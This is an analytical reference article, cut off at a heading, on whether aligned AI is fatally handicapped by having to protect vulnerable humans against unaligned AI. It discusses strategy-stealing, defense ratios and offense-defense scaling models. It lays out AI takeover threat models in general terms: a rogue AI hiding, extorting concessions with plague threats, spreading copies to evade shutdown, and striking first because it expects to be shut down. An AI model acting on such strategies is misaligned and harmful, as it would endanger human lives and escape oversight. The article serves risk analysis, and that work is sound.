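# Is protecting vulnerable humans a bounded cost or a decisive disadvantage for aligned AI?

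## Why human vulnerability matters in a conflict between AI systems

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to act for the people they serve. Most work in the field is about whether developers can trust a single system. A smaller body of writing is about how aligned systems would fare against unaligned ones if developers produced both. In such a conflict, an aligned AI acts for the humans it serves against an unaligned AI whose goals those humans do not share. Both may run on the same chips and plan equally well, but the aligned AI has to keep people alive, and people need air and food and can catch diseases. An unaligned AI with no use for people can let them die or kill them.

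The dispute is over how much protecting people weakens the aligned side. Protection may take only a limited share of that side's resources, which it can spare if it starts with most of the world's resources. Or the need to protect people may give an attacker that starts with few resources a way to win, however many the defender has.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard supplies the labor, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. If an AI as capable as any rival replaces the guard, the labor becomes fully competitive, but the children are still as easy to hurt as before.

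### The strategy-stealing assumption

The usual starting point is *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. One might then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources go to things humans like.

That hope needs an argument, because small shares can grow. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog post, describes an investor who loses half of a fortune to a rival firm. If the rival triples its money every year and the investor only doubles what is left, the investor's share of the total shrinks toward zero. The same could happen to humans who start with 99%, unless something stops the other 1% from growing faster.

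Christiano suggests that an aligned AI could copy an unaligned AI's strategies. His strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later how to use the influence, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from the mathematics of games and doesn't imply spying. In his picture, the aligned AI finds the strategy by the same kind of reasoning the unaligned AI used. For most ways of gathering resources, he thinks the aligned AI can do rather literally what the unaligned AI would have done, with the money going to humans instead.

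The step from "each group can copy" to "humans keep 99%" comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). Taylor models the contest as a game in which each player picks an action and receives a share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. They can depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares as well. Taylor proves that a coalition can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, if it contains at least that fraction of the players and knows how its opponents choose their actions. Here k is any whole number greater than 1.

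In the proof, the coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposition, and any players left over can do what they like. Each group draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the opposition uses. Nothing in the game now distinguishes the opposition from the groups copying it, so all k of them have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the opposition's expected share is at most 1/k. Christiano's example is the case k = 100, where there are 99 groups of humans, each as effective as the AI, and the AI ends with a hundredth.

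This is a minimum, and outcomes above it vary a lot with the game. In one of Taylor's games, a bare majority takes almost everything. A commenter on the post pointed to others in which a coalition of nearly two thirds cannot get more than half. Taylor also notes that, in practice, copying a rival's policy requires knowing it, and that the best way to gather resources depends on where one is, so it is unclear what copying would mean for someone who starts elsewhere.

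The proof depends entirely on symmetry, and nobody has shown that a real conflict between AI systems is symmetric. Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for his assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The first and, in his view, most important is alignment. If people can build smart AI but not aligned AI, they cannot copy the strategy "build a really smart AI." Human fragility is fourth on the list.

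Carlsmith separates the handicap that comes from the difficulty of pointing an AI at good goals, which technical research might remove, from handicaps that come from the content of those goals, such as having to protect "frail biological humans." Successful alignment would leave this second kind of handicap in place, and an AI that did not care about people would not have to protect them.

### Human fragility

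Christiano gives two reasons why humans need to survive a conflict even if their AI does the fighting. The first is that people prefer being alive. The second is that they may need to survive to have the time and space to work out what they really want and to tell their AI what to do. Nobody has written down what humans value in a form that a machine could keep pursuing without them. An aligned AI has something closer to the instruction "do what this human wants," which is a simple description of human values only while the human is around to consult.

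An AI that cares only about paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal) can gain ground on humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or by wrecking the natural ecosystems they rely on. Taylor's symmetry fails here because the aligned side can copy the recipe for the plague, but the plague wouldn't harm an opposing AI. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* notes that killing all humans might increase an AI's power but could not increase humanity's. The post suggests copying ways of thinking instead of sequences of actions, so that humans acquire whatever reasoning let the AI find a clever way to kill them. That would help humans anticipate attacks, but they would be as easy to infect as before, and somebody would still have to pay for masks and air filters.

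The attacker may only need to threaten an attack. In another entry in his list, Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The majority can't make the same threat because it would lose far more than it could gain. Christiano has no strong view about how severe the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal. A credible threat to release a plague would serve the same purpose. Any measure of human vulnerability therefore has to include what the aligned side would concede to prevent an attack, as well as what it would spend to survive one.

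Christiano qualifies this by noting that values carried by machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be more or less of a liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems. This is a good point about a war between machines and unaided humans. It is weaker when both sides have AI, because the aligned AI also needs power stations and chip factories, and it has humans to look after as well. The aligned side can still retaliate by attacking its opponent's infrastructure.

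Christiano also raises the possibility of putting some humans into cold storage and reviving them later. He believes this extreme option is workable, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it and that it almost certainly won't be needed. On the danger of an AI manipulating people, he says humans may be relatively happy to isolate themselves physically from anything scary, but would lose much more by cutting off contact with one another. These remarks suggest that he expects the physical side of the problem to be manageable, though they don't include an estimate of the cost.

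The handicap also depends on the opponent, a qualification that came from a question after Carlsmith's talk. If a rival's own goals require it to protect vulnerable humans, as when it fights for a human faction, it has the same handicap and the asymmetry disappears. The problem is harder when the rival has no humans to protect.

### Two readings of the burden

Christiano calls the need to protect the human "a big extra liability." That could mean a large but fixed disadvantage, or one that grows the longer the conflict lasts.

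In the same essay, Christiano says that humans may care less than AIs do about the long-term future, and so put less of what they own into influencing it. He writes that this "may give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage" without changing the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing. This remark isn't about human fragility, though the two are easy to confuse because the passage on fragility points ahead to a discussion of short-term preferences. To illustrate with invented numbers, if humans hold 99 units out of 100 and devote only half of them to the long run, they have 49.5 units against the AI's 1. They end up with about 98% of the long-run influence instead of 99%. The loss happens once, and after that each unit humans commit competes on equal terms.

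In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai called this reassurance too glib even for that case, arguing that a single loss of this kind could still forfeit much of the universe's potential value if people would, on reflection, want to put much more weight on the long term.

This reasoning does not carry over to human fragility, because an opponent can choose how hard to attack human bodies but does not control how little humans care about the distant future. After the defender has answered one pathogen, the attacker can design another, and defending against the second may require fewer resources than the first, require more, or be impossible.

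The *defensive burden* is the share of its resources that the aligned side must use to keep humans alive under attack. This burden is a *bounded cost* if it stays below a fixed limit as the conflict grows. It is a *decisive disadvantage* if the aligned side cannot keep humans alive with the resources it has, or if the burden grows until the unaligned side prevails.

A bounded burden can still be large. If protecting people never takes more than 40% of a side's resources, the burden is bounded, but whether that side can carry it depends on how the two sides' resources compare at the start. An attacker can also have a decisive advantage without being better at most things. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on whether aligned AI could hold off a hostile AI capable of taking over, describes what it calls the single domain theorem, which states that the whole defense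 fails if the attacker can win in even one domain where winning is sufficient for a takeover. The conclusion more or less follows from the word "sufficient", so the harder question is whether any such domain exists. Still, the theorem explains how a defender with 99% of the resources, excellent computer security and well-guarded power stations could lose to a biological attack. The essay concludes that the balance between offense and defense is uncertain, and that a world with many AI systems might face an existential threat even after researchers had solved alignment.

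### What an answer has to specify

The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* argues that there is no single answer to whether offense or defense has the advantage. The offense-defense balance, meaning the relative ease of attacking and of defending, depends on who the two opponents are, what they can do and what they want. In the essay's example, an invader that wants half of a mountainous country has to spend three times what the defender spends. The same invader with the same weapons might need only to match the defender's spending if it wants the whole country, because a small population cannot cover all of its territory.

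The first step in assessing human vulnerability is to establish the attacker's share of resources. Christiano's 1% is an assumption for the sake of argument, not a forecast. A burden that would barely weaken a side with 99% of resources could cause a side with 55% to lose. The share also affects what the aligned side can do besides shielding people. The Course Correct observes that a face-off with a misaligned system might push the defenders to strike first, and a side with a large majority is better able to do that.

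The kind of attack also matters. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* finds that the balance between offense and defense differs by domain, and rates biology as strongly offense-dominant at present, in a table of estimates it describes as speculative. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One works its way into the economy over a long period, acquires factories and robots, and strikes when it is ready. The other attempts a "blitz" during or shortly after its development, perhaps because it expects its makers to shut it down, and has to use whatever weaknesses and known pathogens already exist. Biological attacks are a particular concern because an unaligned AI has no citizens to infect. A state has a reason not to release a highly transmissible pathogen, since its own citizens would catch it, and The Course Correct builds one of its examples on that fear.

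Any answer depends on the level of technology, so it may change over time. Ready access to vaccines and treatments would make a deliberate pandemic much harder to carry out, and AI that designs pathogens would make it easier. Both may arrive within a few years of each other. Whether the burden of protecting humans levels off as the two sides invest more is partly a mathematical question. Researchers study it with contest success functions, which are formulas for the attacker's expected success given what each side has invested.

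Last, anyone answering the question has to state how many deaths count as defeat. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would not be easy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the decisive event is the loss of control, because an AI in control would have billions of years to kill everyone who remained. Both can be right, because Vermeer is describing how hard it is to kill everyone and the reply is about when the outcome becomes irreversible.

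Christiano's reasons for keeping humans alive suggest another standard for a successful defense. If people matter to the contest because they have to work out what they want and instruct their AI, a fairly small number of survivors might be enough, and his remark about cold storage also suggests this. A few thousand people in sealed shelters could then count as success. Someone who wants to keep all eight billion people alive would call that a catastrophe, and would have to pay for protection in every home and workplace to avoid it.

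## When a defensive cost can be absorbed and when it decides the contest

Keeping people alive might take a large, one-time share of the aligned side's resources, slow its growth every year, or take more resources whenever the attacker commits more. It might also be impossible to guarantee, whatever resources the aligned side uses. These four kinds of burden have very different effects, even if the aligned side starts with Christiano's 99 units of resources against the unaligned side's 1. Unless a source is cited, the calculations in this section are this reference's own. They illustrate how each kind of burden behaves and are not estimates of its real size.

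### A one-time loss

Suppose the aligned side starts with 99 units of resources against 1, protecting people uses up part of its share once, and both sides then grow at the same rate. If the aligned side loses 10%, it has 89.1 units left, or 98.9% of the remaining total. A loss of 50% leaves it with 98.0%, and a loss of 90% leaves it with 90.8%. It would have to lose about 99% before the two sides were equal.

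The result is much worse if the attacker captures what the aligned side loses. If the attacker takes half of the aligned side's 99 units, the aligned side has 49.5 units against the attacker's 50.5 and no longer holds a majority. Money spent on shelters only reduces the aligned side's resources, while a seized factory also adds to the attacker's.

### A lasting drag on growth

Protecting people might instead take a share of investment every year. Say the unaligned side grows at 30% a year and the aligned side at 27%. (A growth rate of 30% is very fast. It is the threshold above which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth in world output "explosive".) The aligned side starts 99 times as large, and each year that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.27/1.30. The two sides are equal after

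t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.27) ≈ 197 years.

If the aligned side grows at only 15%, this takes about 37 years. Its share then keeps falling toward zero, so under steady growth any permanent reduction in its growth rate eventually decides the contest.

But a small drag may take too long to matter. In 197 years at 30%, the unaligned side would multiply its resources by more than 10²². If resources mean anything like energy and materials, that is far more than the sun could power, so growth would stop before the small drag could decide the contest. In the 37-year case, the unaligned side grows about 19,000-fold, from 1% of today's resources to nearly 200 times today's total, and no physical limit obviously prevents that.

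How many years it takes the unaligned side to catch up also depends on how fast both sides are growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative post from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds it plausible that an economy near the limits of technology could double in weeks. If the unaligned side doubled every 10 weeks and the aligned side every 11, the unaligned side would catch up after about 14 years.

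The assumption of steady percentage growth may not hold. Forethought argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger, because the economy can turn its output directly into more labor. In the post's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A side with 99 units would then grow 99 times as fast as a side with 1, so an early majority would largely decide the contest. A defensive burden would have to cancel about 99% of the larger side's growth for the smaller side to keep up.

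That model leaves out copying. A laggard can copy technologies that the leader had to invent, and the post tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. An unaligned AI that stole designs from the aligned side would benefit in the same way, so here strategy-stealing helps the minority.

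### A cost proportional to the attack

The *defense ratio* is the number of units a defender must spend to offset each unit the attacker spends. Suppose the aligned side has 99 units of resources and the unaligned side has 1, which it spends entirely on attacks. If the ratio is 10, the aligned side needs 10 units for defense, or about 10% of its resources. At a ratio of 50 it needs about half, and above 99 it needs more than it has. Nobody knows the ratio, though some researchers have published guesses.

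The highest ratio the aligned side can sustain is its resources divided by the attacker's. If both sides start with equal resources, the aligned side loses at any ratio above 1.

| Aligned side's starting share | Highest defense ratio it can pay | Years until the sides are equal, growing at 27% against 30% | Years until the sides are equal, growing at 15% against 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
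| 75% | 3 | 47 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 94 | 18 |
| 99% | 99 | 197 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 296 | 56 |

A larger starting share helps much more against a proportional cost than against a drag on growth. Raising that share from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum sustainable defense ratio by 11 but only about doubles the time until the two sides are equal.

An attack also uses up the attacker's resources. If defending takes 50 times the resources of attacking, an attacker that uses half of its one unit makes the aligned side use 25 of its 99. That leaves 74 units against half a unit, so the attacker is proportionally further behind than when it started. The same is true of any ratio below 99, as long as the defense works.

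The attacker can avoid this cost by preparing to attack and then waiting. Air filters and vaccine factories have to be in place before a plague arrives, so the aligned side must prepare for whatever the attacker could spend, while the attacker can keep everything it owns invested. Suppose that invested resources grow 30% a year, that the aligned side starts with 100 times the attacker's resources, and that it sets aside enough to offset the attacker's entire holdings. If offsetting each dollar of attack takes $10 of defense, the aligned side's growth at first falls from 30% to 27%, which is the small drag described earlier. But the share set aside has to rise as the attacker catches up, and after about 39 years it takes everything the aligned side has. If offsetting each dollar takes $50, that point comes in a little over four years. So a proportional cost that looks affordable at the start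 can still become a decisive disadvantage if nobody stops the attacker from growing.

### An attack that only has to succeed once

Some attacks may leave the defender at risk however many resources it puts into defense. If a single successful attack would kill everyone, adding more defenses lowers the chance of defeat but doesn't eliminate it, and even a defender with 99% of the world's resources couldn't recover from one failure.

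If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that the defenders stop all of the first 69 is about one half. If they instead learn from each attempt and halve the attacker's chance every time, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds is only about 2%, however long the attacker keeps trying. The defenders start out equally vulnerable in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the risk per attempt keeps falling, which can't be determined by measuring their initial vulnerability.

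*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a blog post whose author calls it not well argued, describes a logical imbalance in which the attacker has to find one vulnerability while the defender has to make sure there are none. But the defender can use general countermeasures that rule out whole categories of attack, instead of finding vulnerabilities one at a time. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that a piece of software cannot fail in certain ways, and an air filter catches airborne germs without anyone having to identify them. If countermeasures like these cover every route to a fatal attack, the aligned side can again bear the burden of defense. Otherwise, it has to stop the attacker from using any route left uncovered.

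The post's main thesis is that a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, because both must understand the same systems and search for the same weaknesses. If so, a weak but trustworthy AI could not protect people from a strong one. According to the post, general countermeasures may be an exception, since proving software correct takes different skills from breaking into it.

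### Threats without an attack

Measuring the resources defenders use leaves out what they might concede. The short post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show how one side can win without attacking. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and both losing at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0.

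Player A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, player B gets the same choices, and pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If B gets a turn, its best move is to press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can work out in advance that if it passes, B will press, which leaves A with an expected 1.2 (60% of 2). Pressing first would give A an expected 1.8, and surrendering gives it 2 for certain. So A surrenders, and B wins without either of them pressing the button. B has the advantage because it cares only about its own victory, while A also loses something if the world ends and so surrenders to avoid that risk.

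A surrenders only because it finds B's victory tolerable. If A valued that outcome at less than 1.8, it would do better to press the button. Humans facing an AI that meant to kill them all would be in this position, since they would gain nothing by surrendering. The game is therefore a better model of an attacker that offers terms than of one that intends extermination.

Such an attacker could take a majority of the resources in stages. Suppose it can threaten a plague with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the aligned side would surrender up to a fifth of its resources to avoid that risk. The first bargain changes the split from 99 units against 1 to about 79 against 21. If the attacker can repeat the threat, the split after four bargains is about 41 against 59. Better protection reduces how much the aligned side would surrender in each bargain. If filters and vaccines cut the plague's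 chance of success to 2%, the attacker needs 34 bargains to take the majority. Spending on defense therefore has value beyond the attacks it stops, because it also weakens threats.

The majority can't copy a threat to release a plague, as in Christiano's example of a minority that threatens to destroy the world. The threat of a plague is also more believable than most doomsday threats, because a plague would not directly harm the AI that released it.

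Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that once developers have solved alignment almost completely, the contest is mostly "unit-sum", with a fixed total to divide as in Taylor's game. He was speaking of people who care mainly about the very long run. Nearly everything they value depends on resources in the distant future, where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. The post's author answered that a large war could destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over. That possibility means the total is not fixed, and it gives an advantage to whichever side is more willing to risk war.

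The author's argument is stronger than Greenblatt's where human lives are concerned. Greenblatt's claim is plausible for distant galaxies, which a plague on Earth would not affect, but less so for the eight billion people alive now, whose deaths would be a loss to one side with no matching gain to the other. Greenblatt acknowledges that strategy-stealing may require people to take very unpleasant measures, such as staying in a bunker that keeps out disease and limiting their contact with outside ideas.

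### Striking first

In a comment on Christiano's essay, one reader used a duel to argue that copying a rival's strategy can fail when the rival strikes first. Bob isn't worried about Fred, who is a faster shot, because he plans to copy Fred's strategy. Fred's strategy is to shoot first, and Bob learns this only after he has been shot. Faster reflexes wouldn't help Bob if he still waited to see what Fred did. The commenter thinks that, with current technology, a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory, but offers no calculation.

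Another commenter replied that strategy-stealing means only that an equally good strategy exists, not that a player should copy an opponent's moves. In this commenter's view, Bob could have thought of shooting first on his own, and his mistake was to wait. The reply is right about the logic, since the coalition in Taylor's proof doesn't wait to see its opponents' moves. The mathematical argument that gave strategy-stealing its name even favors the first player. It shows that in certain games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then play the supposed winning strategy.

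The objector went on to give a narrower version of the objection, which still holds. The human counterpart of "wipe out humanity in a single strike" is "wipe out the rogue AI with overwhelming force", and people can do that only if they know that the AI exists. An AI with 1% of the world's resources has good reason to hide, while eight billion people cannot hide. Both sides might have the weapons for a surprise attack, but people would not know they were in a conflict while the AI stayed hidden.

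Defenders may not know whom they are fighting even after an attack has begun. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that one of the main things they needed to do was establish who was responsible. An exercise is better evidence of what people worry about than of what would happen, but any plan to retaliate depends on identifying the attacker.

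Fear of a hidden first strike also gives the aligned side a reason to act early. A Lawfare article on US cyber strategy warns that a country with strong offensive abilities and very weak defenses is under pressure to strike first. An aligned side with powerful AI and unprotected people would face similar pressure, and it might attack systems that posed no threat.

### Stopping the attacker

A majority can eliminate its opponent instead of matching every attack. Christiano notes that humans with 99% of the resources could do better than copying unaligned AI systems by coordinating to shut them down. If the aligned side used 20 of its 99 units of resources to find and destroy the unaligned side, it would have 79 left and no opponent. It would take a one-time loss instead of a loss that grows with every attack. This also works against a drag on growth, since 37 years is a long time to find a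 rival that is openly building factories.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes something like this between states. Each state would deter its rivals from a reckless bid for dominant AI by threatening to sabotage their data centers, and it could use the same threat to demand inspections. The paper recommends building data centers in remote places, much as nuclear powers put missile silos far from cities, so that an attack on machines would be less likely to kill people. But it says deterrence would be worth little if rogue regimes or extremist groups acquired large numbers of AI chips. An unaligned AI in hiding would be at least as hard to deter as they would.

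*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence requires clear limits that others can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do it. It suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, for instance through a data center's power supply or the factories that make its chips. But it also gives reasons to doubt that governments would act, since they may not develop the methods in time and past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. Aligned AI might help governments move faster, but people would still need the will to authorize an attack on infrastructure that they also use.

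### How exposed AI hardware is

Although an AI cannot catch a disease, it depends on data centers, which are easy to damage. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reported that the company expected a "prolonged" recovery.

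A data center's most important equipment often stands outdoors. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an attacker can disable a data center by hitting its cooling units, generators or gas turbines, without touching the halls that hold the computers. Operators have installed fences and cameras to keep out intruders on foot, but these don't protect against drones.

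Water and power supplies are also weak points. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that a medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons of water a year for cooling, and that larger sites can use 5 million gallons a day. If cooling fails, the computers may shut down or suffer permanent damage. Much of the water comes from small utilities with few IT staff and outdated control systems. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside one Massachusetts town's electricity and drinking water utility. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that an opponent could stir up local anger at data centers and at the power and water projects that supply them.

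Replacing lost chips would be slow. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, point out that most fabrication and packaging of AI chips takes place in Taiwan, that American data centers rely on key parts from China, and that moving these supply chains would take years. Forethought adds that no country could make advanced chips alone without a severe short-term loss of output. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources would be far less self-sufficient than a country. Until it had its own mines, factories and repair robots, killing everyone would cut off its supply of parts and electricity. Building all of that in secret would be hard, so people might notice the AI before a fatal attack made sense for it.

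This argument has two limits. First, an AI that wanted only to extort concessions would not have to be self-sufficient, because it could threaten a plague without intending to release it. Second, the aligned side's data centers are as exposed as anyone's. The American Security Project describes full protection against failure as duplicating an entire site, including its power, cooling and AI hardware, when demand for computing already exceeds supply. The aligned side probably has many more machines to protect than the attacker.

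### An attacker with no fixed address

Attacks on data centers work best against an AI that stays in a few known places. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a hostile AI that has spread copies of itself around the world and no longer needs human maintainers. He examines three responses the United States might attempt alone and at short notice, and finds none reliable.

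The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect, and metal walls without windows would cut the field inside to about a tenth. Other nuclear powers might take the detonations for an attack and retaliate. The pulse would also wreck the power grid and communications that people need, so Vermeer says the option makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it would hurt humanity's efforts to survive. Human vulnerability limits the aligned side's offense as well as its defense, because an AI with shielded robots and backup copies could withstand grid damage that people could not.

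Shutting down the internet has similar drawbacks. One way is to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of that directory, and nine of them are based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more feasible than seizing control of the networks that route traffic. But the directory exists for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling cables and exchange points would slow traffic without stopping it, because there are more than a thousand exchanges and many private connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organize its removal without the internet.

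Vermeer excludes local measures from his study, but he remarks that where defenders can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. An attacking AI can think and grow faster if it gathers its computing in large data centers, but defenders can then find it and switch it off. Scattering makes it much harder to destroy but forces it to rely on stolen capacity and slower connections. It also creates new weak points. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that when several sites train a model together, attackers can intercept the traffic between them.

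The third response Vermeer considers is a "hunter/killer" AI that would enter the machines the rogue AI had infected and delete it. His main worry is that people might be unable to build one that was both strong enough to win and safely under control. This is much less of a worry if the hunter is aligned, as it is in the contest considered here. He also sees an advantage for the hunter, which could run on whole data centers set aside for it, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power on other people's devices and fight their defenses. If an AI's strength depends on its computing power, which Vermeer treats as an assumption, a side with 99% of the world's chips could use that majority directly against the attacker, provided that it found the attacker before the attacker struck.

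## Formal models of how attack and defense scale

A fixed defense ratio simplifies the arithmetic, but the ratio may change as both sides spend more. A defender who needs $10 to offset the attacker's first dollar might need $100, or only ten cents, to offset the thousandth. Protecting people can be a bounded cost only if the ratio stops rising, or rises so slowly that a rich defender never runs out of money.

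Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled how the balance between attack and defense changes in a few simple kinds of conflict. In two of them, a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, more spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They wrote about armies and hackers and left attacks with pathogens for future work, so applying their results to human survival takes some extra steps. Worked numbers without a named source are this reference's own illustrations.

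### Why the defense ratio changes

Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S how well the attack goes. A contest success function F gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D).

S can be the territory an army captures, the number of missiles that hit, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. Investments can be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as armored divisions, or in the welfare people give up to make them.

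Many scholars have described the offense-defense balance with a single number. On one definition, if a state must invest $3 million to defeat an opponent that has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that using a single number means assuming that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. They give a border wall as a counterexample. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half of the border, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German invasion plan of 1940 depended on the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

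They therefore treat the balance as a function of what the defender spends. One of their two measures, the defense ratio for a given level of success, is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can reach that level. The other holds the ratio of spending constant and tracks how well the attacker does as both sides spend more. Neither includes the advantage of striking first, which they set aside as a separate matter.

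### Searching for software flaws

A "zero day" is a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a system contains N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left, the two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction that the defender missed. With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80%, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days. This rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. It rises at first because two small searches mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds.

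The same formula shows how the defense ratio moves. For a system with ten flaws, these are the investments at which the attacker can expect exactly one zero day:

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Defense ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | no amount is enough | – |

An attacker who spent 1,000 units would do no better than one who spent ten, because there are only ten flaws to find. The defender never has to spend more than ten units, whatever the attacker does, so the cost of defense is bounded. The model doesn't establish how large N is in any real system, or whether the defender has the resources to cover it.

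The result is worse for the defender if a single flaw is enough to kill everyone. With nine units of effort on each side, the defender misses one flaw and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding it. In a system with 1,000 flaws where both sides find 99% of them, the attacker can expect to find about ten that the defender missed. A defender can therefore put in nearly all the effort needed for full coverage and still be likely to lose.

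Garfinkel and Dafoe also relax their assumptions and find that the defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, because it repairs more of those the attacker finds. They suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. Two AI systems with similar training might find many of the same flaws, which would help an aligned AI anticipate an unaligned one.

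### Breaking through a front

In the invasion model, an attacker tries to break through a front with N points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. No point has room for more than M units, because any more would get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery, so the attacker fills as many points as it can. To break through, the attacker needs more than B times as many troops at a point as the defender has there. The force that gets through at each point is the number of attackers minus B times the number of defenders, or zero if that is negative. S is the total force that gets through across all points.

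Take ten points, room for one unit at each, and a breakthrough requirement of 2:1. If the attacker has a whole number of units, up to ten, the formula reduces to

E[S] = A × max(0, 1 − D/5).

When the attacker and defender each have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, the attacker gets 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 or 0 units through, respectively. A defender with five units has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop an army of any size.

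That last result depends on the crowding limit, which caps how many troops the attacker can concentrate at one point. Without that cap, the attacker could always bring more than twice what the defender had there, so the defender could never make the front safe by saturating it.

The paper uses the Normandy landings as a historical example. The Allies used disinformation to keep German forces spread along the coast, then ran into congestion on at least one of the landing beaches. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more comfortably. An older and far more detailed model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that growing forces help the attacker first and the defender later.

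Both models describe a single round of fighting in which each side commits everything at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that several rounds would usually give the same pattern, but had not explored this in depth. Leaving out repeated rounds is a significant omission because people have to stay alive year after year.

### Four conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling

The two models are special cases of a general one, in which an attacker can use many separate routes, each side covers some of them, and the results on each route add up to an overall outcome. Offensive-then-defensive scaling follows if four conditions hold together, though it can also occur without them:

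- *Local defense superiority:* an attack achieves almost nothing on a route that the defender has fully covered.
- *Defensive saturation:* with enough investment, the defender fully covers every route.
- *Gap exploitation:* at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to get something through on at least one route, because it covers that route much better than the defender does.
- *Aggregative success:* the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it achieves almost nothing on every route, and achieves something significant if it does so on any route.

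Attackers gain at first by exploiting gaps, but they eventually lose if the defender meets all three of the other conditions. Otherwise, attacks may keep getting worse as both sides grow.

### Missiles, interceptors and independent failures

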